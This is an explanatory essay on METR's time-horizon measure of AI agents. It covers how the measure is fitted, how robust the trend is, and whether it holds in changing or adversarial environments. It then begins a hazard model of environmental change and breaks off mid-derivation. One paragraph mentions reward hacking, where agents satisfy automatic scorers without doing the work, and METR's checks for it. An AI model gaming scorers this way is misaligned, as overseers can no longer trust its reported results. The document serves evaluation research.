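# Do AI agents' time-horizon trends hold in environments that change and adapt?

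## What is a time horizon, and when does an environment count as changing or adapting?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or gives up. Researchers call the software that supplies the tools, memory and loop a scaffold. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with a given probability, 50% unless otherwise stated. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measurement in March 2025. It caught on because it turns a benchmark score into something easy to picture, such as an agent that succeeds about half the time on jobs that take a programmer two hours.

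The time horizon on software tasks has grown exponentially, and many forecasts of when AI will take over month-long projects extrapolate that trend. But in most of the tasks used to measure it, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. In much paid work, colleagues edit the same files, customers change their minds and competitors react. Agents might have shorter horizons in such conditions, or their horizons might grow more slowly, or both. A shorter horizon and slower growth would affect a forecast very differently.

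### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which begins with timing people. Software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 attempts at tasks that ran from a second to 30 hours. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, t is two hours (the ordinary average would be two hours and twenty minutes). A fourth who gives up after six hours does not change t. For 21 tasks without human times, the researchers used their own estimates.

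Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer judged the runs. Some tasks yield a graded score, which the team turned into a pass or a fail at a threshold that stands for human performance. To these passes and fails they fitted, for each agent, a logistic curve:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Tasks in large families of similar tasks each get less weight, so sixteen variants of one problem count as four problems.

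Suppose an agent has an h of two hours and a β of 0.6, using base-2 logarithms. A 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than h, so the expression inside σ is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the agent succeeds 77% of the time. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than h, which gives −1.2 and a success rate of 23%. The 80% horizon requires σ(x) = 0.8, so x ≈ 1.39 and the task is about 2.3 halvings shorter than h, or 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so this gap is typical. The same curve would put the agent's 99% horizon at about 36 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could change the result substantially.

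METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can manage, based on how long the task takes people. A two-hour horizon is often misread to mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

These people are also new to the code, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tried a small set of repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' success was consistent with the contractors' times. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore be doing work that would take an insider ten or twenty minutes.

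When an agent has a 50% success rate at a given task length, much of the apparent chance comes from differences between the tasks, some of which it can do and some of which it cannot. OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passes every run on about a third of the tasks, fails every run on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern throughout METR's data. An agent's repeated runs at a task all agree 83% of the time, while about 60% would be expected if runs were independent and depended only on the task's length.

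### The trend and its newest points

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubles every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240 days), so it multiplies by about 3.4 each year.

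Such a line has a level, which is how long the horizon is at a given date, and a slope, which is how fast the horizon grows, usually stated as a doubling time. Lines with similar slopes can have very different levels. The 80% horizons in the same data double every 204 days, nearly the same rate as the 50% horizons, but they are four to six times shorter. METR has also seen similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons across subject areas.

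Progress since then has been faster than the original trend predicted. There were already signs of this at the time, since o3 was above the trend and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, opens with the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025 with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, followed two and a half months later at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that by March her January forecast already looked much too low. She had put the longest horizon at the end of 2026 at 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40.

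On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's capability measurements, using a suite of much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), a news report on the update that draws on The Information. That is about tenfold growth a year. A working week is about 40 hours, so the horizon reached the top of Cotra's range more than a month before the end of the year.

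### How firm the trend is

The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate, for a reason Kwa and colleagues gave at the start. Tasks that take people equally long can differ a great deal in how hard they are for an AI. If a suite happens to contain eight-hour tasks that are easy for an AI, every agent's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

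Estimates of the longest time horizons have been very imprecise. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was still 2.3 times the estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older suite. Opus 4.6's estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra advised against taking that estimate literally because the best models were passing nearly every task, which made it hard to distinguish between them. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite it then had. The longer tasks from November ease the shortage of hard tasks, but Faisal reports that their human times are also mostly estimates.

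In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the entire calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, since a task that some people fail is longer than the successful times suggest.

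The available data could not test for a more serious error, in which recorded times fall further short of true task lengths as tasks get longer. If true length is recorded length times a constant c, every horizon h is also off by a factor of c, log h shifts by log c for all agents, and the slope does not change. But if the people who attempted the harder tasks were better than those who attempted the easier ones, true length grows as some power γ of recorded length, with γ above 1. Log h is then multiplied by γ, and the doubling time is divided by γ. For example, if two tasks have recorded times in a ratio of 8, but equally skilled people would have shown a ratio of 16, γ is 4/3 and a doubling time of 207 days becomes 155. Progress would then be faster than the chart suggests. Mistakes in the estimated times of the longest tasks could also change the slope, in either direction.

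Nguyen and Fithian questioned another assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They inferred the difficulty of 228 tasks from which of 26 AIs had passed each one, and let the relation between human time and difficulty take any smooth rising shape. Their curves predicted results on tasks outside the fit better than METR's method did. In their fit, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Some of their horizon estimates of roughly 2 to 15 minutes fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

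They do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the agents' estimated abilities directly, on a rescaled axis and without converting them to human time, the points fell almost exactly where METR's horizons do. But they warn that the next, longer tasks may not keep the roughly straight relation between log time and difficulty. A flat stretch in that relation would appear on the chart as a burst of growth, and a steep stretch as a stall. METR itself notes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius, where each degree is the same amount of warming. It seems right to read the slope as a growth rate of task length, but to be careful about reading it as a growth rate of capability.

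Scoring also requires judgement, because agents sometimes satisfy the scorer without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its runs for this automatically and by hand, and several human reviewers then decide whether to re-score the runs it finds. Since the fit uses only passes and fails, each decision directly affects h. These decisions matter most for long tasks, which are so few that a handful of runs can move the curve.

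### Static, changing and co-adapting environments

Suppose an online shop's pricing program has a bug that overcharges customers who pay in a foreign currency. An agent receives a copy of the code, finds the bug, fixes it and runs the tests. This environment is static, meaning that it changes only when the agent acts on it.

A static environment can still surprise an agent. METR describes its typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Those problems were in the code from the start, though it may look to the agent as if the environment is changing.

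Now suppose the agent makes the same repair in the shop's shared code while colleagues are also at work. Two hours in, one colleague renames a function that the agent's fix relies on. Later, another moves the table of exchange rates to a different server. They had planned this work beforehand and would have done it whatever the agent did. An environment that changes during the task regardless of the agent's actions is a changing environment, which the technical literature calls nonstationary. When the agent worked alone, it didn't need to notice that something it had read an hour earlier was no longer true. Here the repair may fail if the agent doesn't notice, however good it is at finding faults in code.

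Next, the shop puts the agent in charge of competing with a rival on price. The agent cuts the price of a kettle, and the rival's manager does the same. After some weeks, the manager notices that the agent matches every cut within the hour and starts using this to lure it into selling at a loss. The agent may then learn to recognise the lure. An environment is co-adapting when it contains other actors who change their behaviour in response to the agent, while the agent may change its own in response to them. The agent now has to do more than notice change, because the manager has had the most reason to study whichever tactic worked best last month.

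A rival can react to the agent without making the environment co-adapting. If the rival is a script that always charges 1% less than the agent, its prices change only when the agent's do, and always by the same rule, so the environment is static by the definition above. An evaluation that uses this script has a frozen opponent, meaning an actor whose way of behaving stays fixed throughout (a frozen partner is the cooperative equivalent). A good result against it shows that the agent can find and exploit one fixed rule. If the script also runs a sale every Friday, the environment is changing. If the script's owner rewrites it after seeing how the agent exploits it, the environment is co-adapting, even though the agent interacts only with the script.

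One can usually tell static, changing and adapting environments apart by imagining that the agent stops work for a week. In a static environment, it returns to find everything as it left it. In a changing one, it finds differences that would have been the same whatever it had done before the break. If the differences depend on how it behaved before the break, someone has been adapting to it. Real workplaces mix all three. For example, a colleague who renames functions on a schedule may also start checking the agent's work more strictly after its first bad correction.

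How much change an agent meets also depends on how long it takes to finish the task, which the time horizon does not measure. If colleagues change the code every two hours, a programmer who needs eight hours for the repair will face about four changes, while an agent that finishes in two hours will face about one. Speed therefore gives the agent some protection. It gives much less when the task requires waiting for outside events, as pricing does, because no agent can find out in an afternoon how a rival will behave over a quarter.

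### Change between test and use

An agent can also have trouble when the cases it later meets differ from those it was trained or tested on, which is called distribution shift. For example, an agent that did well at repairing programs from 2025 may have trouble with the shop's code if that code relies on a library released in 2026. The environment is still static, because nothing changes while the agent works.

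Distribution shift and change during a task require different remedies and different evidence. An evaluator can deal with the new library by retesting the agent on fresh repairs that use it. Those tests won't show how the agent copes when a colleague renames a function halfway through a repair, unless they include such changes. An agent tested in shared code that other people are editing may face constant change at work but no distribution shift, because its tests included the same kind of change.

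Whether a change comes before a task or during it depends on the task's length. A new version of a library nearly always arrives between an agent's one-hour repairs, but it arrives partway through a three-month project. As horizons grow from hours to weeks, changes that used to happen between the test and the job will increasingly happen during the job.

### Level and slope across environments

If working in shared, busy code cuts every agent's time horizon to a quarter of what it is in a private copy, the trend line for busy code on a logarithmic chart has the same slope as the line for private copies but sits two doublings lower. Agents in busy code then reach any given horizon later by a fixed delay. If the cut is instead to a half for an agent with a one-hour horizon, to a quarter at ten hours and to an eighth at a hundred, the line for busy code has a lower slope and the delay keeps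 growing.

A single measurement is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities. If a 2026 model does badly in a changing environment, that is evidence about the level of the time horizon. Measuring the slope requires testing several generations of models on the same changing tasks and on a static version for comparison. Human completion times must also be measured under the same conditions. When colleagues rename functions during a task, people take longer too, so the task counts as longer, and the horizon falls only if the disruption hurts agents more than people.

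Nguyen and Fithian's results show that horizons jump when agents pass through a range of task lengths where difficulty barely rises with human time. If a suite of static tasks has such a range and a suite of changing tasks has none, or has one at different task lengths, the two horizon trends can have different slopes for a while even if agents are improving at the same rate on both.

The measure also assumes that success falls as tasks get longer. This is strongly true of METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian recount that on video-understanding tasks, METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success, and doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. In a changing environment, an agent's success might depend more on how often and in what way the environment changes than on how long the task is. A short repair in code that changes every ten minutes could be harder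 than a long one in code that changes once a day, and a time horizon averaged over the two would not predict success on either.

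## How static are the tasks behind the trend?

The tasks behind the time-horizon trend are almost entirely static. In an appendix to METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ systematically from real ones, and warn that these differences may keep the trend from carrying over to real work. The environments typically don't change significantly unless the agent acts on them. No task involves interacting with another autonomous agent. Few tasks make the agent ration a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. A program scores every task, which constrains the form of the answer and leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements.

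Some of these properties are connected, so a suite without other actors leaves out several difficulties at once. A blunder in chess is damaging because an opponent can exploit it, and Kwa and colleagues cite competition as one reason mistakes have worse consequences in real tasks. They also expect other agents to make tasks harder by requiring strategy, prediction and coordination in real time.

### The original tasks

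The original suite has 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single-step tasks that take people seconds, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 come from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning, security and reasoning tasks, and seven are eight-hour research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench benchmark. In one of the longer HCAST tasks, the agent must make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without changing what it does. The program uses past prices, which don't change while the agent works.

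Building tasks this way has practical benefits. METR needs to give several people the same problem and run agents on it many times. If a task's files changed unpredictably between attempts, two engineers' times would no longer be comparable. Kwa and colleagues say they avoided tasks that punish single mistakes partly to keep down the cost of timing people. On such a task, one wrong move late in an eight-hour attempt could waste the day's measurement.

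Automatic scoring may also make the tasks easier for AI than real work of the same length. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, pointed out that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, and do so extensively. This makes it hard to create gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. Static tasks suit this kind of training particularly well because a developer can reset one and let the model try again thousands of times, which isn't possible with a rival firm.

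A few of the tasks are not perfectly static. Some instructions refer to information on the internet, which changes constantly, though a simple fact on Wikipedia will rarely change in the minute it takes to look it up. In some RE-Bench problems, the agent starts training runs that continue while it does other things, but the agent itself causes those changes. In another, the agent turns GPT-2 into a chatbot, and its score is how often a separate model prefers the chatbot's answers to those of two other versions of GPT-2, which stay fixed.

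Five tasks appear to conflict with METR's statement that no task requires competing with humans or other agents. In a footnote to the same paper, Kwa and colleagues mention that the agent in these tasks writes code that must be robust to an adversary. Both statements can be true if the adversary is another frozen opponent, a program that attacks the code in a fixed way. They probably mean this, because they distinguish agents from programs when they define competition later in the paper.

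Models from 2024 and early 2025 did far better than earlier ones such as GPT-4 on tasks that require defeating an opposing strategy. Kwa and colleagues list these among five kinds of task with large gains, but they found the five by looking for tasks on which earlier models did substantially worse, so large gains were guaranteed. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether agents improve faster or slower on these tasks than on others.

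### The newer tasks

METR has enlarged the suite twice. In January 2026, it expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR planned to add most of the remaining HCAST tasks and some new ones, which would make the suite larger but not much less static. METR also says on its time-horizon page that the tasks are much cleaner than most real work, which often involves other people and has results that no algorithm can score.

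The lack of other people in the tasks makes very long horizons hard to interpret. In the January post for METR, the author noted that every task in the original suite is self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager for three years, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. The author thinks the suite can't be used to tell which, because no task requires interacting with a human.

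The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which focuses on abilities relevant to AI research, added the much longer tasks of Time Horizon 2 and a separate set of tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

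These tasks partly fix the problem with automatic scoring, but they don't address the lack of change or of other actors. The METR researcher who grades a proposed evaluation starts only after the model has finished, and the philosophical arguments stay the same while the model reads them.

Newsroom America describes the new time-horizon tasks as longer and more open-ended than the old ones, but mentions no changing environments or other actors. Length and openness don't make an environment change, so a week-long repair to a private copy of some code is as static as a ten-minute one. Based on this description, the recent acceleration to a doubling about every 3.6 months is evidence of growth in static environments only.

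### The messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues examined whether the differences between their tasks and real ones affect the trend. Two contractors and a researcher checked each HCAST and RE-Bench task for 16 features that the team expected to be typical of harder real-world tasks and relevant to how well agents do. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

Many of the features have nothing to do with change. For example, a task gets a point if it comes from a real-life problem, contains an unusual constraint, or gives the agent no way to check its answer along the way. Five features are more relevant here. The examples in the table are set in an online shop where an agent works on prices and code.

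| Feature | When a task has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic environment | For a significant part of the task, the environment changes in ways that matter to success, even if the agent does nothing | Colleagues rename functions while the agent repairs the code |
| Suboptimal behaviour exploited | The agent competes against agents or programs that actively exploit weaknesses in its behaviour or output | A rival lures the agent into selling at a loss |
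| Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with other agents or services in real time, or manage several live processes at once | The agent and a colleague have to switch two connected systems over at the same moment |
| Irreversible mistakes | A fairly weak human worker would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake, in the first half of the work, that permanently lowers the achievable score | The agent sends every customer the wrong refund |
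| Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect or something else did | Sales fall just after a price change, but also just after a holiday |

A dynamic environment is essentially a changing environment as defined earlier. No feature corresponds to a co-adapting environment. A task gets the same point for exploited behaviour whether it has a fixed attacking program or a rival who studies the agent for months.

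By this count, METR's tasks are quite clean. Their average score is 3.2 out of 16, and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

To test whether messiness matters, they predicted agents' success rate on each task from its length and compared it with the actual rate. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points relative to the prediction. For an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task, that is about the same as making the task one and a half times as long. Messiness explains about a quarter of the variation that length does not (R² = 0.251).

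This penalty probably can't be extended to real work. A research paper would score 6 to 12 points higher than the average METR task. If each point lowered the success rate by 8.1 percentage points, agents would do 47 to 96 percentage points worse than on an average task of the same length, which would put their success rate below zero on many tasks. Kwa and colleagues use the straight line only as a rough summary, and they had no tasks in most of the range that the extrapolation would cover.

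They then split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner group and tracked success rates over time. On tasks shorter than an hour, agents gained about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. Agents did worse on the messier tasks throughout, but the researchers found no sign that progress on them had plateaued or was much slower. This is the best evidence in the original paper that messiness lowers the level of the trend without changing its slope.

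### What the messiness result supports

Equal gains in percentage points don't quite mean equal growth in time horizons, because the curve that relates success to task length is steepest in the middle. On the usual curve, with a β of 0.6, if agents went from 50% to 90% on the cleaner tasks, their horizon on those tasks doubled about 3.7 times. If they went from 20% to 60% on the messier tasks, their horizon there doubled only 3.0 times, nearly a fifth more slowly. But if they went from 5% to 45% on the messier tasks, it doubled 4.6 times, faster than on the cleaner ones. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large difference in slope between the groups than against a modest one.

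A bigger limitation is that the researchers added all 16 features together. A task can be messier than average even if nothing in it changes and nobody else takes part, because it gets four points for having a real-life source, being novel, requiring a search for information and offering no way to check the answer. Given how Kwa and colleagues describe the suite, most of the messier tasks must be roughly like this.

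The five tasks with an adversary are too few to make much difference to the overall trend. Suppose the messier group contained 50 tasks, including these five, and agents made no progress on the five. If success on the other 45 rose by 44 points, the group would still show a gain of about 40 points, and the comparison might not reveal the lack of progress against adversaries.

Testing each feature separately would help, but there may be too little data. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, uses METR's transcripts to test explanations for why agents are so much stronger on some of METR's tasks than on others. It found little or no support for any of them. The post attributes this mostly to the limits of the dataset and of its own method, so the result is not good evidence that task properties don't matter.

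The size of the penalty also depends on when Kwa and colleagues chose the features. They had read failed runs and noticed that agents struggled without clear feedback and often failed to look for information they needed. For example, agents that could read a guide to a programming interface typically guessed at its commands and opened the guide only after an error. The researchers accept that they chose features partly because the models of the time struggled with them, which could exaggerate the penalty for those models. They expect the messiness score to predict less well for models released much earlier or later, so subtracting 8.1 points from the success rate of a model from late 2026 would be a mistake.

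Agents' habit of checking only after an error could cause serious problems in a changing environment. If a colleague renames a function, the agent's code stops working and the agent has a reason to look. But if a colleague changes an exchange rate from daily to monthly averages, the code still runs, and an agent that waits for an error will keep using the wrong figures. METR's static tasks rarely test whether agents catch such changes. On those tasks, agents did get better at recovering from their own mistakes. Repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's o1.

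### When disorder lengthens a horizon

One of METR's own experiments contradicted the intuitive view that disorder shortens time horizons. In the original task, the agent searches nested folders of research documents to answer a question about the "AR report". The researchers made a messier version by replacing the folder names with random numbers and giving the files meaningless names such as "final". They also removed the report's name from the question and said only that the answer was somewhere in the folders.

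People took 53 minutes on the messier version, compared with 24 on the original, yet o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. The messier version didn't give the name, so o1 searched more widely and found the document more often.

An agent that succeeds 34% of the time at a 24-minute task has a horizon of about 11 minutes on a curve with a β of 0.6. One that succeeds half the time at a 53-minute task has a horizon of 53 minutes. Scrambling the files would have made o1's horizon nearly five times as long if this were the only task in the suite.

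The experiment involved one task and about a hundred runs, so the rise in o1's success could be luck. With 50 runs of each version, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. o1 also seems to have benefited from the new wording of the question, not from the scrambled files. But even if o1 had still succeeded 34% of the time, its horizon would have grown from 11 to about 25 minutes because people took longer.

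The same could happen when an environment changes during a task. If 40 files are renamed, a programmer has to relearn where everything is, while an agent can search all of them in a second. An agent's success rate could then fall while its horizon rises, so both are worth reporting.

### Horizons in other domains

We can also look for an effect of change by comparing horizons across different kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* does this for nine existing benchmarks, using only scores that others had published. Where a benchmark gave only an overall score, the researchers assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score, given the estimated task lengths. Many of these estimates are rough, so the results for any single benchmark are noisy.

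| Domain | 50% horizon, early to mid 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen, or websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

The time horizons of agents that operated a computer were about two years behind those of agents that wrote code, but were growing at a similar rate. Environmental change probably explains little of this gap, since a desktop that waits for the next click is about as static as a folder of code. OSWorld, which introduced one of the benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Poor perception can evidently shorten a horizon as much as one might expect a changing environment to. Horizons are even shorter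 for physical work. The January post for METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Among the domains compared, self-driving most clearly involves change and other actors. Traffic moves whatever the car does, and other drivers and pedestrians respond to the car. Self-driving also has the slowest progress, at about 0.6 doublings a year. If traffic were the reason, this would be evidence that horizons grow more slowly in environments that change and adapt. Slower growth would matter far more for forecasts than a difference in horizon length at a given time.

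But self-driving also differs from the other domains in ways unrelated to traffic. Tesla's software is not a language model with tools. METR used a different method for it, based on the time between failures, and it is the only domain whose data come from real use rather than a benchmark. Any of these differences could explain some of the slower growth. Isolating the effect of traffic would require comparing the same system's progress on empty and busy roads over several years.

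METR also warns that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, which would make growth across domains look faster than it is. Benchmark tasks are usually easy to run and score, which makes it easier for developers to train models on them. METR expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in the same domain, but it doesn't know by how much, or whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of growth.

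## How would a changing environment alter the trend and the forecasts built on it?

Whether a changing environment would lower the trend line or bend it depends on how agents fail at long tasks. METR's logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer. It doesn't show how failures build up while an agent works, and without knowing that, we can't model the effect of, for example, a colleague reorganising the code on the second day.

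### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered the simplest such account, taken from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which a run that has not yet failed fails. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human working time. A 60-minute task then exposes the agent to the same total risk as six 10-minute ones, and success decays with task length the way a radioactive substance does:

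p(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. An agent with a two-hour half-life succeeds at 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour ones. This would explain why an agent that can manage a day's work can't manage two days' work by doing the same thing twice. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one step fails the task, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes.

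The hypothesis implies that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise. Halving the hazard doubles all these horizons, so the hypothesis also explains why Kwa and colleagues found matching growth rates at 50% and 80%. With a doubling time of seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take just under two years.

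Ord drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, even though his have one adjustable number and METR's have two. An exponential curve fitted the results of the people METR timed less well. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so the curve predicts a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives. The actual rate was more than 20%. Ord's paper gives the prediction as 6.25%, apparently because it halves the rate each time the task length doubles instead of every hour and a half, so the discrepancy is bigger than the paper suggests. People may be better than agents at correcting their mistakes, or the graph may be misleading because it pools people of different ability.

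### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the next simplest curve in survival analysis, the Weibull. It has one extra number, the shape k:

p(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model again. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every AI model, clustering around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Better models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but about the same k.

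The shape of the hazard curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal far from it. On a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard succeeds 0.4% of the time, and one with a k of 0.6 succeeds 9% of the time. With the human k of 0.37, the success rate is 22%, in line with that of METR's human participants on 12-hour tasks. On very short tasks, a lower k means a lower success rate. If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, its 99% horizon is 1 minute 44 seconds with a constant hazard but only about 6 seconds with a k of 0.6.

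METR's logistic curve fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull, yet the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the logistic curve predicts. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Forecasts of when agents will do work that demands such reliability are therefore uncertain even if the environment doesn't change.

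If an agent's hazard really fell as it worked through a task, change would be particularly damaging. An agent that had learned its way around some code would be past the risky stage, but if a colleague reorganised the code, the agent would have to learn it again and its risk of failure would rise. However, the hazard curve can fall even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half, which suit it better, have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent will succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 42% of five-hour tasks. Someone who reads these figures as one survival curve will conclude that 27% of runs fail in the first hour but only 7% of the remaining runs fail in the fifth. The hazard seems to fall to about a quarter of its initial level, though it is constant within each task, because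 the longer tasks that the agent passes are mostly the ones that suit it. Ord had already warned of this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that different hazards can produce the same logistic horizon curve. When the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it usually is in METR's data, the curve could come entirely from tasks that differ in difficulty but each have a constant hazard, or equally from tasks in which the hazard rises. The proof allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty by any amount, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Under that assumption, the curve gives only a lower limit for k. For a logistic curve with METR's typical β of 0.6, that limit is about 0.87, and every larger value of k fits exactly as well, so a larger suite of tasks would not narrow the range.

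Running the same task several times can help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, two runs carry as much total risk as one run of a similar task twice as long, so the chance that both succeed equals the chance of one success at double the length. This stays true after averaging over easy and hard tasks. The matching length is less than double if the hazard rises within a task and more than double if it falls. In Zhao's model, it is 2^(1/k) times the original length, which is 2 times for k = 1, about 1.4 times for k = 2, and 4 times for k = 1/2. So one can find k by comparing how often single runs succeed at different lengths with how often pairs do.

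Zhao applied this to METR's public records, which include more than 40,000 runs in the older release and 24,000 in the newer. No model showed a clearly falling hazard. For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the typical matching length was 1.3 to 1.4 times the original, which points to a rising hazard. In the older release, the result held for all five such models when Zhao compared only runs started at different times, to guard against technical faults that make runs fail together. In the newer release, it held for three of the five models that allowed this check. The result disappeared for all ten models when Zhao kept only the tasks whose lengths came from timing people.

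In an independent calculation that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría found that requiring four successes in four runs shortens horizons by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. If every task had a constant hazard, the factor would be four. Repeated runs of a task therefore give more consistent results than the half-life model predicts, as Nguyen and Fithian also found.

Calling this a rising hazard also assumes that an eight-hour task is like a two-hour task that continues for six more hours. METR's data can't be used to check this because they contain no task at two lengths. Longer tasks may instead be harder from the start, with difficulty growing faster than the time humans need. If mistakes compound as the agent works, an unnoticed change is worse early in the task than late, but the timing may not matter if long tasks are just harder. Zhao suggests cutting the same task off at several points, running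 each version repeatedly, and planting errors to see whether agents recover. A similar experiment could also introduce changes in the environment.

### Adding change to the half-life model

A constant hazard is still a convenient starting point because risks from different sources add up. The following model uses it to illustrate how a changing environment could affect the trend. The model is not a finding, and its numbers are round to make the arithmetic easy.

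Let a be the agent's horizon in a static environment, in human hours. The chance that it avoids ruining a task of length t by its own mistakes is 2^(−t/a). Suppose that events outside its control, such as a colleague renaming a function, can also invalidate its plan, with a 50% chance of at least one such event in e clock hours. We use clock hours because the rate of these events doesn't depend on how much work the agent gets done. If the agent does s hours of human work per clock hour, the task takes t/s clock hours, and the plan survives with probability 2^(−t/(s·e)).

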